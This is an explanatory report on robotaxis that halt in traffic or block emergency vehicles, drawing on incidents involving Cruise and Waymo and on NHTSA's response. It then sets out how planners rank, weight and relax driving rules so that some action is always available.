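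The summary also gives no mileage, so the ten crashes cannot be compared directly with an overall crash rate such as Goodall's figure of one every 160,000 miles. If Cruise's cars had driven 5 million miles in the period, ten crashes would be one every 500,000 miles, well below Goodall's rate, but over 1 million miles they would be one every 100,000, which is above it even though the ten include only crashes linked to hard braking. A low overall crash rate would also not rule out a serious stopping problem, because a car can block a fire engine without crashing.

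### Traffic that has to go around

San Francisco's transport agency complained in 2023 that robotaxis repeatedly made unplanned stops in travel lanes and blocked cars, buses, light rail and streetcars. A single stationary car can hold up a whole streetcar line because streetcars cannot change lanes to get past it, as cars and buses sometimes can. Tandon and colleagues label the stops failures of control and planning but do not give a cause for each.

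Going around a stopped vehicle transfers some of the risk to other people. During a power cut in San Francisco, according to Tandon and colleagues, autonomous vehicles stopped abruptly and drivers had to swerve around them. In severe weather in Austin, Texas, several vehicles pulled over in places where they partly blocked traffic, including near a ramp. They also blocked other drivers' view of the road ahead, which left those drivers less time to notice hazards, and police had to step in. The Austin stops were fallback stops, the vehicles' planned response to bad weather, and the mistake lay in the choice of where to stop.

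The total delay from a blocked lane grows faster than the length of the stop. Suppose 2,400 vehicles an hour use a road with two lanes in their direction, and each lane can carry 1,800. If a robotaxi blocks one lane, the queue grows by 600 vehicles an hour, or ten a minute, and reaches 200 after 20 minutes. Once the lane is clear, the road can carry 3,600 an hour, so the queue shrinks by 20 a minute and disappears in another ten minutes. The total delay is half the peak queue times its duration, ½ × 200 × 30 = 3,000 vehicle-minutes, or 50 vehicle-hours. A 40-minute stop doubles both the peak queue, to 400 vehicles, and its duration, to an hour, so the total delay quadruples to 200 vehicle-hours.

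*'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'* (Wilson, 2026) describes two Waymo cars that stood at a traffic light for 50 minutes with a line of cars behind them. The driver directly behind sat through ten green lights before calling 911. A video taken from behind cannot show why the cars didn't move. Their rules may have permitted no way forward, but a fault, a lost connection or a long wait for remote help would have looked the same.

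A vehicle can also be right to stop but stop in the wrong place. On the morning of 18 November 2026, a storm flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reports that a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from the street and blocked one of the few passable lanes. The person who filmed it said the blocked lane was the shallowest of the flooded lanes.

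Driving into flood water can be far worse than waiting. Firefighters rescued two people from stranded cars elsewhere in the city that morning, and in May Waymo had recalled vehicles that, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), might slow but not stop for a flooded lane. The recall may have made the cars quicker to stop at water, but this is a guess. The flood explains why the car on Oak Street stopped, but not why it stayed in a lane that other drivers were using. The cause could have been a misjudgement of the water's depth, a rule against entering water, or a wait for instructions.

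### Ambulances and fire engines

Early in 2026, a shooting in Austin killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. Tandon and colleagues report that a Waymo blocked an ambulance near the scene until first responders took control of the car and steered it aside. AI Directory, in a summary of complaints from city officials, says a driverless vehicle blocked an ambulance in Austin for about two minutes, apparently in the same incident. Tandon and colleagues do not say whether the delay changed any victim's outcome.

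They treat this as a fallback stop. Axios (2026) gives a simpler explanation, which is that the robotaxi was picking up a passenger. If that is right, the car made an ordinary stop and then failed to make way for an ambulance. A better fallback manoeuvre would not have helped, because the car would have needed to detect the emergency and abandon the pick-up.

Other reports give less detail. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) cites local media reports that in late May a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building, but it gives no cause. AI Directory reports that the head of San Francisco's fire department said Waymo vehicles frequently block fire station exits. Tandon and colleagues' table includes an incident in Hollywood in which a food delivery robot held up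 a fire truck at a junction.

Police officers often cannot wave a stopped autonomous vehicle out of the way. An Austin police leader said that Waymo's cars often do not respond to officers' hand signals, contrary to what the company had told first responders. City officials said that reaching Waymo's remote staff had sometimes taken longer than before. Waymo replied that it values the feedback and has trained more than 35,000 emergency responders. Tandon and colleagues cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds to decide, but only under controlled conditions with a fixed set of gestures. Smoke, darkness or an officer half hidden by a truck would make gestures harder to recognise.

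The US government responded on 8 July 2026, when Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to the developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders (NHTSA, 2026). The letter covers vehicles that blocked ambulances and firefighters, drove into emergency scenes, or ignored flares and traffic cones. Morrison rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency", a safety engineering term for a design that is inadequate for the situation even when the system works as intended. The term would cover a hierarchy that ranked "finish picking up the passenger" above "make way for an ambulance", but it would also cover a car that failed to detect the siren.

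The letter names no company or incident, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) notes that it followed several high-profile incidents involving Waymo. The letter also sets no pass-or-fail standard, such as a maximum time to clear the path of a fire truck. Morrison asked developers to present their solutions at meetings that NHTSA would schedule by the end of July, and warned that the agency would use its enforcement powers against those that did not address significant safety concerns. Human drivers who impede emergency crews can face fines and even jail, but Axios points out that the equivalent penalty for a company is unclear.

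NHTSA had begun work on national performance standards and new safety guidance for autonomous vehicles, according to *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied the letter. About a week later, Transport Topics (2026) reported that the meetings had yet to take place. In late July, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill that would require NHTSA to set minimum safety standards for how autonomous vehicles interact with first responders, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. Unlike the letter, a binding standard would give the agency something to measure vehicles against.

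### Passengers

On the morning of the November flood, Edward Frazer tried to take a Waymo from North Beach to Mission Bay, a few miles across San Francisco. After an hour and a half, Frazer posted a video from the car, which had pulled over about ten times when it reached flooded streets. Frazer could no longer reach Waymo's support staff and suspected that too many people were calling at once. Barmann quotes the post, in which Frazer called the ride by far the worst of about 500.

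Each of those stops may have been sensible by itself. The car pulled over instead of stopping in a lane, and it set off again afterwards, which is better than many of the robotaxis described above managed. But a passenger cares about the whole trip, and a vehicle that judges each stop separately does not account for the nine it has already made. The water plainly caused the trouble, though Frazer's video cannot show whether the car was following a fallback procedure or looking for a route.

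None of the eleven incidents in Tandon and colleagues' table involves a stranded passenger, so their discussion of this subject is mostly hypothetical. They worry mainly about people with disabilities. A car might, for instance, stop next to an accessible kerb ramp without detecting that construction equipment is blocking it. A fallback stop in a live lane could be much more serious for a passenger who uses a wheelchair, who may have to stay in the car until help arrives, whereas a passenger who can walk may be able to leave, at some risk.

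How quickly a vehicle gets remote help, and how good that help is, may also depend on the company. Edward Markey, a US senator who investigated remote assistance, wrote to NHTSA in March 2026 that the companies' policies, standards and staff qualifications "vary widely", and asked the agency to investigate (Markey, 2026).

### One cause, many vehicles

A human driver's mistake usually stops one car. Robotaxis in a fleet tend to run the same software, drive the same streets and depend on the same remote staff, so a single problem can stop many of them. Treating the stops as unrelated can therefore understate the risk of many happening together. For example, if 1,000 cars each had a one-in-1,000 chance of a bad stop on a given day, and the stops were unrelated, the chance of ten or more that day would be about one in ten million.

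In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in North Beach, clustered in the travel lanes of narrow streets and unable to move. San Francisco described the episode in its filing against Cruise's expansion, which Tandon and colleagues list as a court case. That August, days after Cruise received approval for round-the-clock commercial service, cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections in a series of incidents, according to a committee paper of the California State Assembly.

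The largest episodes since then all took place in San Francisco:

| Date | What happened | What is known about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2025 | Robotaxis stopped in the road during a power cut | The power cut was the trigger, but the accounts below do not say how it led to the stops |
| 4 July 2026 | Dozens of Waymos stalled after a fireworks show | Gridlock, and empty batteries in several cars |
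| 18 November 2026 | Waymos stalled on Oak Street and elsewhere | Flooded streets |

Tandon and colleagues do not say how many vehicles stopped during the power cut or for how long. The date comes from a Reuters photograph of a halted Waymo in Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). A power cut could stop a robotaxi in several ways, such as by turning off traffic lights, disrupting the mobile network or producing more requests for remote help than the staff can handle. Of these, only the unlit traffic lights could have directly involved the vehicle's driving rules.

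On 4 July, Waymo robotaxis stalled in traffic after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that crews had to tow several with empty batteries and that one resident sat in traffic for two hours. The crowds would have caused delays even without robotaxis, so it is impossible to tell how much of the two-hour delay Waymo caused. The empty batteries were a failure of fleet management, and changing the driving rules would not have moved those cars.

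According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), Waymo tracked the forecast for the November storm and put fewer cars on the road, but it didn't pause service until about 11 a.m., some 40 minutes after the stop on Oak Street. Another of its cars was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service again before the next storms arrived, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports. Pausing in advance avoids having to decide where each car should stop, but it works only for hazards that can be forecast.

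The assumption that someone can end a stop is also weaker when many cars stop at once. Tandon and colleagues mention a company that has 70 remote operators on duty at any time. If 500 cars asked for help at once and each request took two minutes, the last cars would wait 14 minutes before anyone looked at them. On an ordinary day, with a few requests a minute, the same staff would answer immediately, so the long waits would barely change the company's average response time over a year.

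### Moving again

The most serious injury in these cases occurred when a stopped car moved again. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the Cruise car steered right and braked hard but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over out of traffic and dragged her forward. She survived with severe injuries.

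Tandon and colleagues write that the Cruise vehicle judged the situation unsafe and came to a sudden stop, "which in the end caused more harm", although their table mentions that it dragged the pedestrian. In Cruise's account, however, the initial stop was the right response, and the further harm came when the car moved again. The case therefore supports staying stopped after hitting someone, and Cruise's remedy was a software update that would have kept the car stationary.

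Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after many collisions and stay in place after others, depending on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. On 2 October the software misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact and therefore chose to pull over.

According to Carrier Management (2024), the engineering consultancy Exponent, which examined the accident for General Motors, found that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and got its own position wrong. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, so pulling over would have achieved little. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that her feet and lower legs were in view of one of the car's cameras from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not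 classify or track her as a person.

The car moved about 20 feet (6 m) at 7.7 mph, which takes less than two seconds, too little time for a remote operator to understand what was happening and intervene. The cause is unusually well documented. The software applied its rule to a false description of the collision, so this was not a rule conflict. Reordering the software's duties would not have helped, because it had not detected that someone was underneath the car.

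Cruise estimated that its collision software could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By Goodall's figures, an ordinary American vehicle would have about 60 crashes in 10 million miles, though most would presumably be far less serious. Cruise said it took about three weeks of searching old driving data and running simulations to find out how often the fault might recur.

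Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to Fortune (2024), which cites documents that Bloomberg News reviewed. Anyone who relied on that account would have recorded the accident as a successful stop, which shows why the order of events matters. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless licence on 24 October, according to Luu's notes on a law firm's report into the affair.

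A stopped car can also create a smaller hazard when it starts moving again. In 2022, police in San Francisco pulled over an autonomous car that was driving at night without headlights. After an officer walked away from it, the car moved forward and then stopped again with its hazard lights on. Tandon and colleagues attribute the movement to control, but the movement alone does not show whether the car had lost track of the officer, had classified the police stop as over, or was moving to a safer place to wait.

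### Looking for a rule conflict

If strict rules had made a car stop in one of these incidents, its logs would contain the evidence. An investigator would first check that the car had correctly detected what was around it and that its brakes, battery and radio connection were working. The investigator would then need to find in the logs that the planner had evaluated a path forward and rejected it because of a particular rule. The investigator could also replay the situation in simulation with that rule relaxed or ranked lower. If the simulated car drove on safely, the rule or its ranking was a cause of the stop.

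Companies can do this kind of work, and Cruise similarly used old driving data and simulations to review its collision software. But a bystander's video or a city's complaint contains none of this evidence. The planning label in Tandon and colleagues' table is too broad to supply it, because it could cover a bad choice of stopping place, a poor prediction or a rule that forbade every way out.

One official document comes close to naming a ranking of hazards as a cause. In June 2026, Waymo recalled software that could let its cars enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to a failure to recognise the construction zone, or to both. A later version of the report (NHTSA, 2026) describes a remedy that gives construction zones a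 more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards and improves the response to emergency vehicles when a car detects that it may be in such a zone.

The wrong priority made these cars keep going into construction zones they should have stayed out of, which is the opposite of a needless stop. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the state barred Waymo from its freeways in November after further incursions. It is unclear whether Waymo's software ranks such hazards strictly or weighs them against one another. The recall report also does not establish how often the wrong priority was to blame, since in some cases the car may not have recognised the construction zone.

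## Ranking rule violations so that an action always exists

When hard constraints rule out every path, the planner has nothing to choose from. Engineers usually solve this by letting the planner break any rule and comparing the available paths by which rules they break and how badly. Only physical limits, such as tyre grip, remain hard constraints.

### Slack

In the van example, the car stays out of the oncoming lane if y ≤ 2.55, where y is the distance in metres from the lane's right edge to the centre of the car. To soften this limit, an engineer adds a slack variable s, which measures the breach:

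y ≤ 2.55 + s, with s ≥ 0

The planner chooses s along with the path and incurs a penalty that grows with s. A path down the centre of the lane needs no slack, and the path past the van, at y = 3.45, needs s = 0.9. Every path satisfies the softened limit for some value of s, so this limit can no longer make the problem infeasible.

The shape of the penalty determines whether the car obeys a rule whenever it can. Suppose the planner minimises a total score, and drifting s metres over the line lowers that score by 10 units per metre before any penalty, perhaps through gentler steering. With a penalty of w × s, any weight w above 10 outweighs that reduction, so the car stays in its lane. With a penalty of w × s², the penalty for a tiny breach is smaller than the reduction, and the total is lowest at s = 5/w. That is 5 cm at a weight of 100 and half a millimetre at 10,000, but never zero. Many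 engineers use squared penalties anyway, because solvers handle smooth functions better.

### Scoring a breach

Slack measures the breach of one limit at one moment, while a planner has to compare whole paths. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), by Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy, therefore defines a rule as a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score. Zero means full compliance, and a larger number means a worse breach. The framework has "*no* concept of infeasibility", so the vehicle has to pick the least catastrophic outcome even when every outcome is terrible.

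A score has to measure how badly the car breaks a rule. If keeping to a 45 km/h speed limit scores 0 and exceeding it scores 1, a car that has to exceed the limit briefly has no reason to slow down again. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes.

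One objection is that such scores are arbitrary. Suppose the car can pass the van in two ways. It can leave half a metre of clearance, which puts it 0.9 m over the centre line for 3 s, or it can creep past with 10 cm to spare, which puts it 0.5 m over for 6 s. The slow pass is better if the score is the greatest distance over the line, but the quick pass is better if the score is the time spent over it. Traffic law doesn't specify which measure to use, so an engineer has to decide.

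Some ways of scoring violations give a long halt no worse a score than a short one. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) give a simple example in which a car that strays at most 1 m into the next lane scores 1 m. In their tests, they scale every score to between 0 and 1. They average the score for driving below a minimum speed over the whole trip, so a car that stands still throughout scores 1 whether the trip lasts ten seconds or an hour.

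### Why a complete ranking always yields a path

Once every rule has a score and a place in a single order, the planner can rank the paths lexicographically. It compares two paths on the most important rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. If the set of paths is finite and not empty, it always has a best member, and the proof is short:

1. Keep only the paths with the lowest score on the top rule. A finite, non-empty set of numbers has a smallest member, so at least one path remains.
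2. From those, keep only the paths with the lowest score on the second rule. Again at least one remains.
3. Continue to the last rule. Call any path that is still left x.
4. Compare x with any other path y. If y is also left, the two tie on every rule. If y dropped out at some rule, it had matched x on all the rules above and scored worse on that one, so x beats y.

If several paths remain at the end, they have identical scores, so the planner can take the first one in its list. The set of paths is never empty, because the car will follow some path even if the software does nothing.

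The proof requires a finite set of paths. If a car had infinitely many paths with scores of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, each would be worse than the next and none would be best. A planner that compares a finite list of candidates avoids this problem. One that can vary the steering continuously needs extra conditions to guarantee that a best path exists, and these usually hold in practice.

The steps of the proof can also be used to plan. The planner minimises the breach of the top rule, keeps that minimum as a constraint, and then minimises the breach of the next rule. With L levels of rules and an ordinary objective at the end, this takes L + 1 optimisations each time the car plans.

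### Rulebooks and unranked rules

Designers may be unable or unwilling to rank every pair of rules. Censi and colleagues allow for this with a rulebook, a finite set of rules whose order may leave some pairs unranked. Path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some higher-ranked rule.

Their example has an obstacle in the road and four paths:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close |
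|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes |
| b | no | no | yes |
| c | no | yes | no |
| d (longer than c) | no | yes | no |

The rule against being blocked comes first. The rules about the lane boundary and clearance come next, unranked against each other, and a preference for short paths comes last. Every other path beats a, and c beats d because it is shorter. Path b stays in its lane and c keeps enough clearance, but neither beats the other because those two rules are unranked. Both are undominated, meaning that no other path beats them.

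A finite set of paths always has at least one undominated member. A search can start with any path and move to another whenever that one beats it. It can never return to a path it has left, so it must end. But it may end at b or c, depending on where it began, so a planner that repeated the search ten times a second could switch between them as the car approached.

Censi and colleagues leave the manufacturer free to fill the gap, with its developers adding priorities until the order is complete. If they rank lane-keeping above clearance, b wins, and if they rank clearance higher, c wins. Developers may also merge two rules of equal rank into one, for example as a weighted sum, or add a new rule at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these three changes reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook, though adding a rule higher up could.

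This lets a government fix the top of the order and companies fill in the rest. Censi and colleagues think that priorities for safety and liability should be set by regulation after public debate, not by engineers. One of their experiments shows why the choice matters. They gave the planner false input showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the other lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. When collisions that were its own fault ranked above those that someone else caused, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way, which protected the company from blame but made the impact harder.

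The number of rules is another difficulty. In 2019 nuTonomy's production software had about 15, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. Few members of the public could judge a ranking that long, though they could judge its top few places.

### The van with scores

The table scores both versions of the van example on three rules, most important first. The oncoming lane is clear.

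| | Van at 10 m: swerve | Van at 10 m: brake | Van at 40 m: pass | Van at 40 m: stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact speed | 0 | 3 m/s | 0 | 0 |
| Distance over the line | 0.9 m | 0 | 0.9 m | 0 |
| Delay | almost none | long | a few seconds | until the van moves |

At 10 m, swerving is better in the first row, so the planner doesn't compare the other two. The planner with hard constraints had no path in this situation, so the ranking solves that problem. At 40 m, the paths tie in the first row and stopping is better in the second, so the car still waits behind the van. A ranking guarantees that the planner picks an action, but that action may still be a permanent halt.

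Whether the car goes around the van or waits depends on where progress ranks. In Censi and colleagues' example with four paths, the rule against being blocked outranks lane-keeping, so the car goes around. But their sketch of a full hierarchy for a driverless taxi puts progress goals near the bottom, with comfort. If lane-keeping ranks above progress in that hierarchy, the taxi would wait behind the van.

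### Two planners that stopped

Xiao and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving company Motional, soon ran into this halt in simulation. They had built a planner that first tries to keep every rule. If it finds no path, it relaxes the least important group of rules and tries again, then the next group, then both together, and so on up the order. In one scenario, a parked vehicle stands partly in the lane and someone has just got out of it. The planner relaxed only the minimum speed rule, and the car stopped behind the parked vehicle. This was correct under their ranking, but they remarked that it might not be desirable. To get the car past, they relaxed the lane-keeping rule by hand.

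*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021), the extended version of the work, calls the halt undesirable. It also tests a version of the planner that uses only what its sensors detect within 20 m. This version stopped behind the parked vehicle in a simpler scenario too, and the researchers moved that vehicle slightly off the centre of the lane so that the car could get by. They suggest adding a "reach goal" rule, ranked above lane-keeping but below the maximum speed limit and staying on the drivable surface.

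The method is also slow. N groups of rules give 2^N combinations to relax, which is 8 for three groups and 4,096 for twelve. The sensor-based version took about 0.9 s per step, during which a car at 13 m/s travels nearly 12 m.

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, made planning much faster by combining the ranked rules into a single score for each path. A path gets a bonus for each rule it keeps, and each bonus is slightly more than double the one for the next rule down. With three rules, the bonuses are about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01, so keeping only the top rule scores 8.12, more than the 6.05 for keeping both of the others. An extra term, too small to overturn this order, separates paths that keep the same rules. The planner scores 7,776 rough paths on a graphics processor and refines the best one. This took about 0.1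 s on average and never more than 0.14 s, although in the tests the planner was given the other vehicles' future movements.

Two of Veer and colleagues' scenarios closely match the van at 10 m and at 40 m. In both, a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and a moving vehicle occupies the lane to the left. The car went around on the shoulder when it was going too fast to stop. Otherwise it stopped, because the rule against crossing a solid line ranked above the minimum speed rule. They present this as the planner working correctly, which is true under their ranking.

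Another drawback is that their bonuses depend only on whether a path keeps a rule, not on how badly the path breaks it. If every path ends in a collision, none earns the top bonus, and a path that stays in its lane outscores one that crosses a lane line to soften the impact. The lexicographic ranking described above would place the path with the gentler collision higher.

### A price for delay

Ranking progress strictly above lane-keeping gets the car past the van, but any delay, however short, would justify any distance over the line. For example, the car would cross into the oncoming lane to save half a second behind a bus that was about to pull away.

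Weights allow something in between. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 100 for each metre over the line and 10 for each second of delay. Passing the van puts the car 0.9 m over the line, for a penalty of 0.9 × 100 = 90, the same as for 9 s of delay. The car therefore passes if it expects waiting to take over 9 s longer than passing, and otherwise stays where it is. If a designer raises the penalty to 1,000 per metre where the line is double yellow, the threshold becomes 90 s.

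The planner then has to estimate the wait. Many planners look only a few seconds ahead. One that looks 3 s ahead counts at most 30 against waiting, which is less than the 90 against passing, so it would never pass the van unless its designers added an estimate of the delay beyond those 3 s. That estimate could reasonably grow the longer the van stands still, since a van that hasn't moved for two minutes is probably not about to move.

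If the planner adds collisions to the same sum, however, a long enough delay will outweigh a collision. At 1,000 for each m/s of impact speed, an impact at 3 m/s adds as much to the sum as a five-minute wait. Designers can avoid this by using both methods. They keep collision at the top as a strictly ranked rule and combine lane-keeping and delay in a weighted sum at the rank below, which is one of the three changes that Censi and colleagues allow. No delay can then outweigh a collision, but the designers still have to specify how small a risk the planner may ignore.

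### Weights at ten plans a second

The alternative is to put everything in one sum but set the weights very far apart. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, tested this in a research controller called W-SQP. They work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of the truck maker Daimler Truck. Their controller sorts nine families of rules into four tiers and penalises the square of the slack in each:

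| Tier | Examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | avoid collisions, stay within the road edge | 100,000,000 |
| Regulation | speed limit, traffic lights, route | 100,000 |
| Comfort | gentle braking and cornering | 100 |
| Efficiency | following distance | 1 |

The controller can relax every rule, including collision avoidance, except the limits on acceleration, steering and speed. It plans 3 s ahead, ten times a second, and records how far it relaxed each rule so that an engineer can review the violations later.

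The weights heavily favour safety but do not give it strict priority. Exceeding the speed limit by 1 m/s for one time step carries a penalty of 100,000, the same as going about 3 cm too far towards the road edge. The controller would breach the road-edge margin by less than this to avoid the speeding, which a strict ranking would never allow.

Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the controller in simulation on 150 complex traffic scenes from Waymo's public recordings, with other vehicles that reacted to it. It scored 93.6% on sixteen safety and regulatory rules, against 93.7% for a replay of the human driver's actions and 91.8% and 91.5% for two simpler planners. Its compliance was lower than the replay's on some rules, by 2.9 percentage points on staying off surfaces where cars cannot drive, 2.3 on the speed limit and 2.1 on keeping to the drivable surface, mostly in scenes where the car had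 strayed far from the human's path. The replayed human could not react to the simulated traffic, which may have made the controller look better by comparison on rules about distance.

To test whether the order of the tiers mattered, the researchers gave all four the same weight. The average shortfall against the human on the sixteen rules grew from 0.04 points to 0.91 when every weight was 10,000, and to 1.03 when every weight was 100,000,000. This suggests that the order helps and that large penalties alone do not. But the confidence interval for the 0.04 figure runs from a shortfall of 1.07 points to an advantage of 0.52, so the differences are small compared with the variation between scenes.

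The tests provide little evidence about the van. The controller has no rule about lane markings, and a weak term pulls it towards where the human driver was at each moment, so it had a reason to follow if the human went around an obstacle. Hajieghrary and colleagues recognise that a planner could look safe merely by not moving, and they recommend also reporting progress along the route. On that measure the human scored 0.93 and the controller 0.91, while a stationary car would score close to zero.

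Computing time is still a problem with a single optimisation. Half the plans took under about 28 ms, but the slowest took 5.74 s. The slow plans came mostly from the hardest scenes, where the problem was also worst conditioned, which supports Gerdes and Thornton's warning about penalties of very different sizes. With a limit of 90 ms on the solver, no plan took longer than 104 ms, but in 11.9% of cases the solver ran out of time and returned its best attempt so far. Some of these attempts were physically impossible, in the worst case placing the car 15.5 m from where its own commands would take it. The researchers therefore had the simulated car follow the commands and ignored the predicted position. In the runs without a time limit, the solver failed in 0.58% of cases and the car braked gently instead. A car with soft constraints still needs a fallback, because the proof that a best path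 exists does not guarantee that a computer will find it in time.

To keep the optimisation problem small, all the rules in a tier share one slack variable at each time step, which must cover the largest breach among them. A breach of one rule can therefore loosen the others. Breaches of the collision rule are measured in square metres, and breaches of the road-edge rule in metres. If the car is 2 m from another vehicle's centre when the rule requires 3 m, the slack rises to 3² − 2² = 5. The car could then go 5 m beyond its permitted road-edge margin at no extra penalty, just when it might be swerving. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge the mixed units and suggest dividing each breach by the rule's own threshold. That would make the numbers comparable, but the rules would still share the slack.

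### When weights reproduce a strict ranking

Engineers who set weights far apart usually hope to get the same result as a strict ranking with less computing. A second paper from the same group, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, works out when they do. Let x* be the path that the strict ranking selects, J(x) the ordinary cost of a path x, and Vᵢ(x) its score on level i. The weights wᵢ reproduce the ranking's choice exactly when, for every available path x,

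J(x) + Σ wᵢVᵢ(x) ≥ J(x*) + Σ wᵢVᵢ(x*)

This condition only restates that x* has the lowest weighted total, but it has a useful geometric version. If each path is a point whose coordinates are its scores and its cost, a set of weights determines the tilt of a flat surface. The weights work if a surface with that tilt can pass through x* and leave all the other points on one side. When penalties grow in proportion to the breach and the constraints are linear, a computer can calculate the whole range of suitable weights and choose a set well inside it.

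With squared penalties, no finite weights reproduce the ranking if breaking a rule would lower the ordinary cost at all. The breach shrinks in proportion to 1/w but never reaches zero, as in the example of drifting over the line. The July controller used squared penalties, so no weights could have made it match a strict ranking in such cases.

The results are also evidence against the common practice of setting weights far apart, such as 100:10:1 for safety, law and comfort. When Hajieghrary and colleagues calculated weights from recorded driving, the three were nearly equal in nine of eleven types of scene. Where the data set a minimum for the comfort weight, it was about 89, compared with 10 in the usual choice. Each weight has to be large enough to outweigh what the car could gain by breaking the rule, but it doesn't have to be many times larger than the next. In simulation, the calculated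 weights roughly doubled the planner's precision on events involving legal rules, which is one of the paper's measures of how closely the planner follows the strict ranking.

This seems to contradict the earlier test, in which equal weights did worse. The results probably differ because the two controllers penalise breaches differently. With squared penalties, a larger weight always shrinks the remaining breach, so it helps to put the largest weight on safety. Raising a weight above the necessary minimum brings no further benefit when penalties are proportional.

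No single set of weights worked at every moment sampled from a drive, and a set that worked at one moment had typically failed by the next sample. Hajieghrary and colleagues propose using weights most of the time, with a monitor that switches to the slower level-by-level method when the weights stop matching the ranking. So far the monitor catches only some of these mismatches.

The theory also assumes that the problem is convex, which roughly means that a path halfway between two acceptable paths is also acceptable. Driving often breaks this assumption. For example, a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the path halfway between runs into it. The researchers therefore solve a simplified version of the problem near the current path, so the guarantee applies to small adjustments but not to the choice of which side to pass on.

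### Whether the rules are still duties

A planner that can break any rule by accepting a penalty no longer seems to follow deontological rules. If it minimizes a single weighted sum of penalties, it doesn't, because enough lesser violations can outweigh even a collision.

A strict ranking keeps more of the original idea, because no saving of time or comfort can outweigh a collision. But it still adds up scores within each rule. In Xiao and colleagues' planner, the score for keeping clear of pedestrians combines the scores for each person nearby. Suppose one path comes very close to a single pedestrian, who scores 0.6, and another comes fairly close to two, who score 0.35 each. The totals are 0.6 and 0.7, so the planner takes the first path and puts all the danger on one person. Someone who thinks the car owes a separate duty to each pedestrian may well object, since the one in danger gains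 nothing from the other's safety. Scoring has turned the prohibition "do not endanger a pedestrian" into the goal "endanger pedestrians as little as possible".

Designers do not have to convert every rule in this way. A hard constraint causes infeasibility only if the car might be unable to obey it. No car can always avoid collisions, because that depends partly on other people. But on a straight road, a car in working order can always obey the rule "never steer onto the pavement", since it can brake in its lane instead. Designers can keep a few such prohibitions absolute, above the ranked scores, as long as at least one action always satisfies them all at once.

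## Situations the rules did not foresee

A ranking determines which of the designers' rules gives way in a conflict, but sometimes no written rule fits, as when a traffic signal has lost power. A rule can also apply exactly as written yet require something its designers would never have wanted, as when it keeps a car waiting behind a broken-down van even though the oncoming lane is empty. Adaptability is the ability to act acceptably in both kinds of situation.

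### Why no list of rules is complete

Goodall argued in 2014 that rules alone cannot give an automated vehicle a complete ethics. The argument has four premises:

1. A computer applies a rule literally, without the common sense that people bring to it.
2. Almost any short rule, if read literally, requires something absurd in some situation.
3. Designers can correct the rule for that situation, but roads keep producing new ones.
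4. To write the corrections, somebody has to decide what is right in each situation, and people do not agree.

Read literally, Asimov's First Law would forbid a car from braking hard before a collision, because braking might give the occupants whiplash. New situations come from freak accidents, new road designs and vehicle upgrades.

The claim about literal reading is right for a constraint such as y ≤ 2.55, but less convincing for a rule containing the word "pedestrian", because cars usually recognise pedestrians with software trained on examples rather than given a written definition.

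Cars keep meeting situations their rules did not foresee, but these may become rarer as designers correct the rules. Suppose a car meets one every 1,000 km, and each round of corrections halves the rate. After ten rounds, it would meet one about every million kilometres. A fleet that drives 5 million km a week would still meet about five a week.

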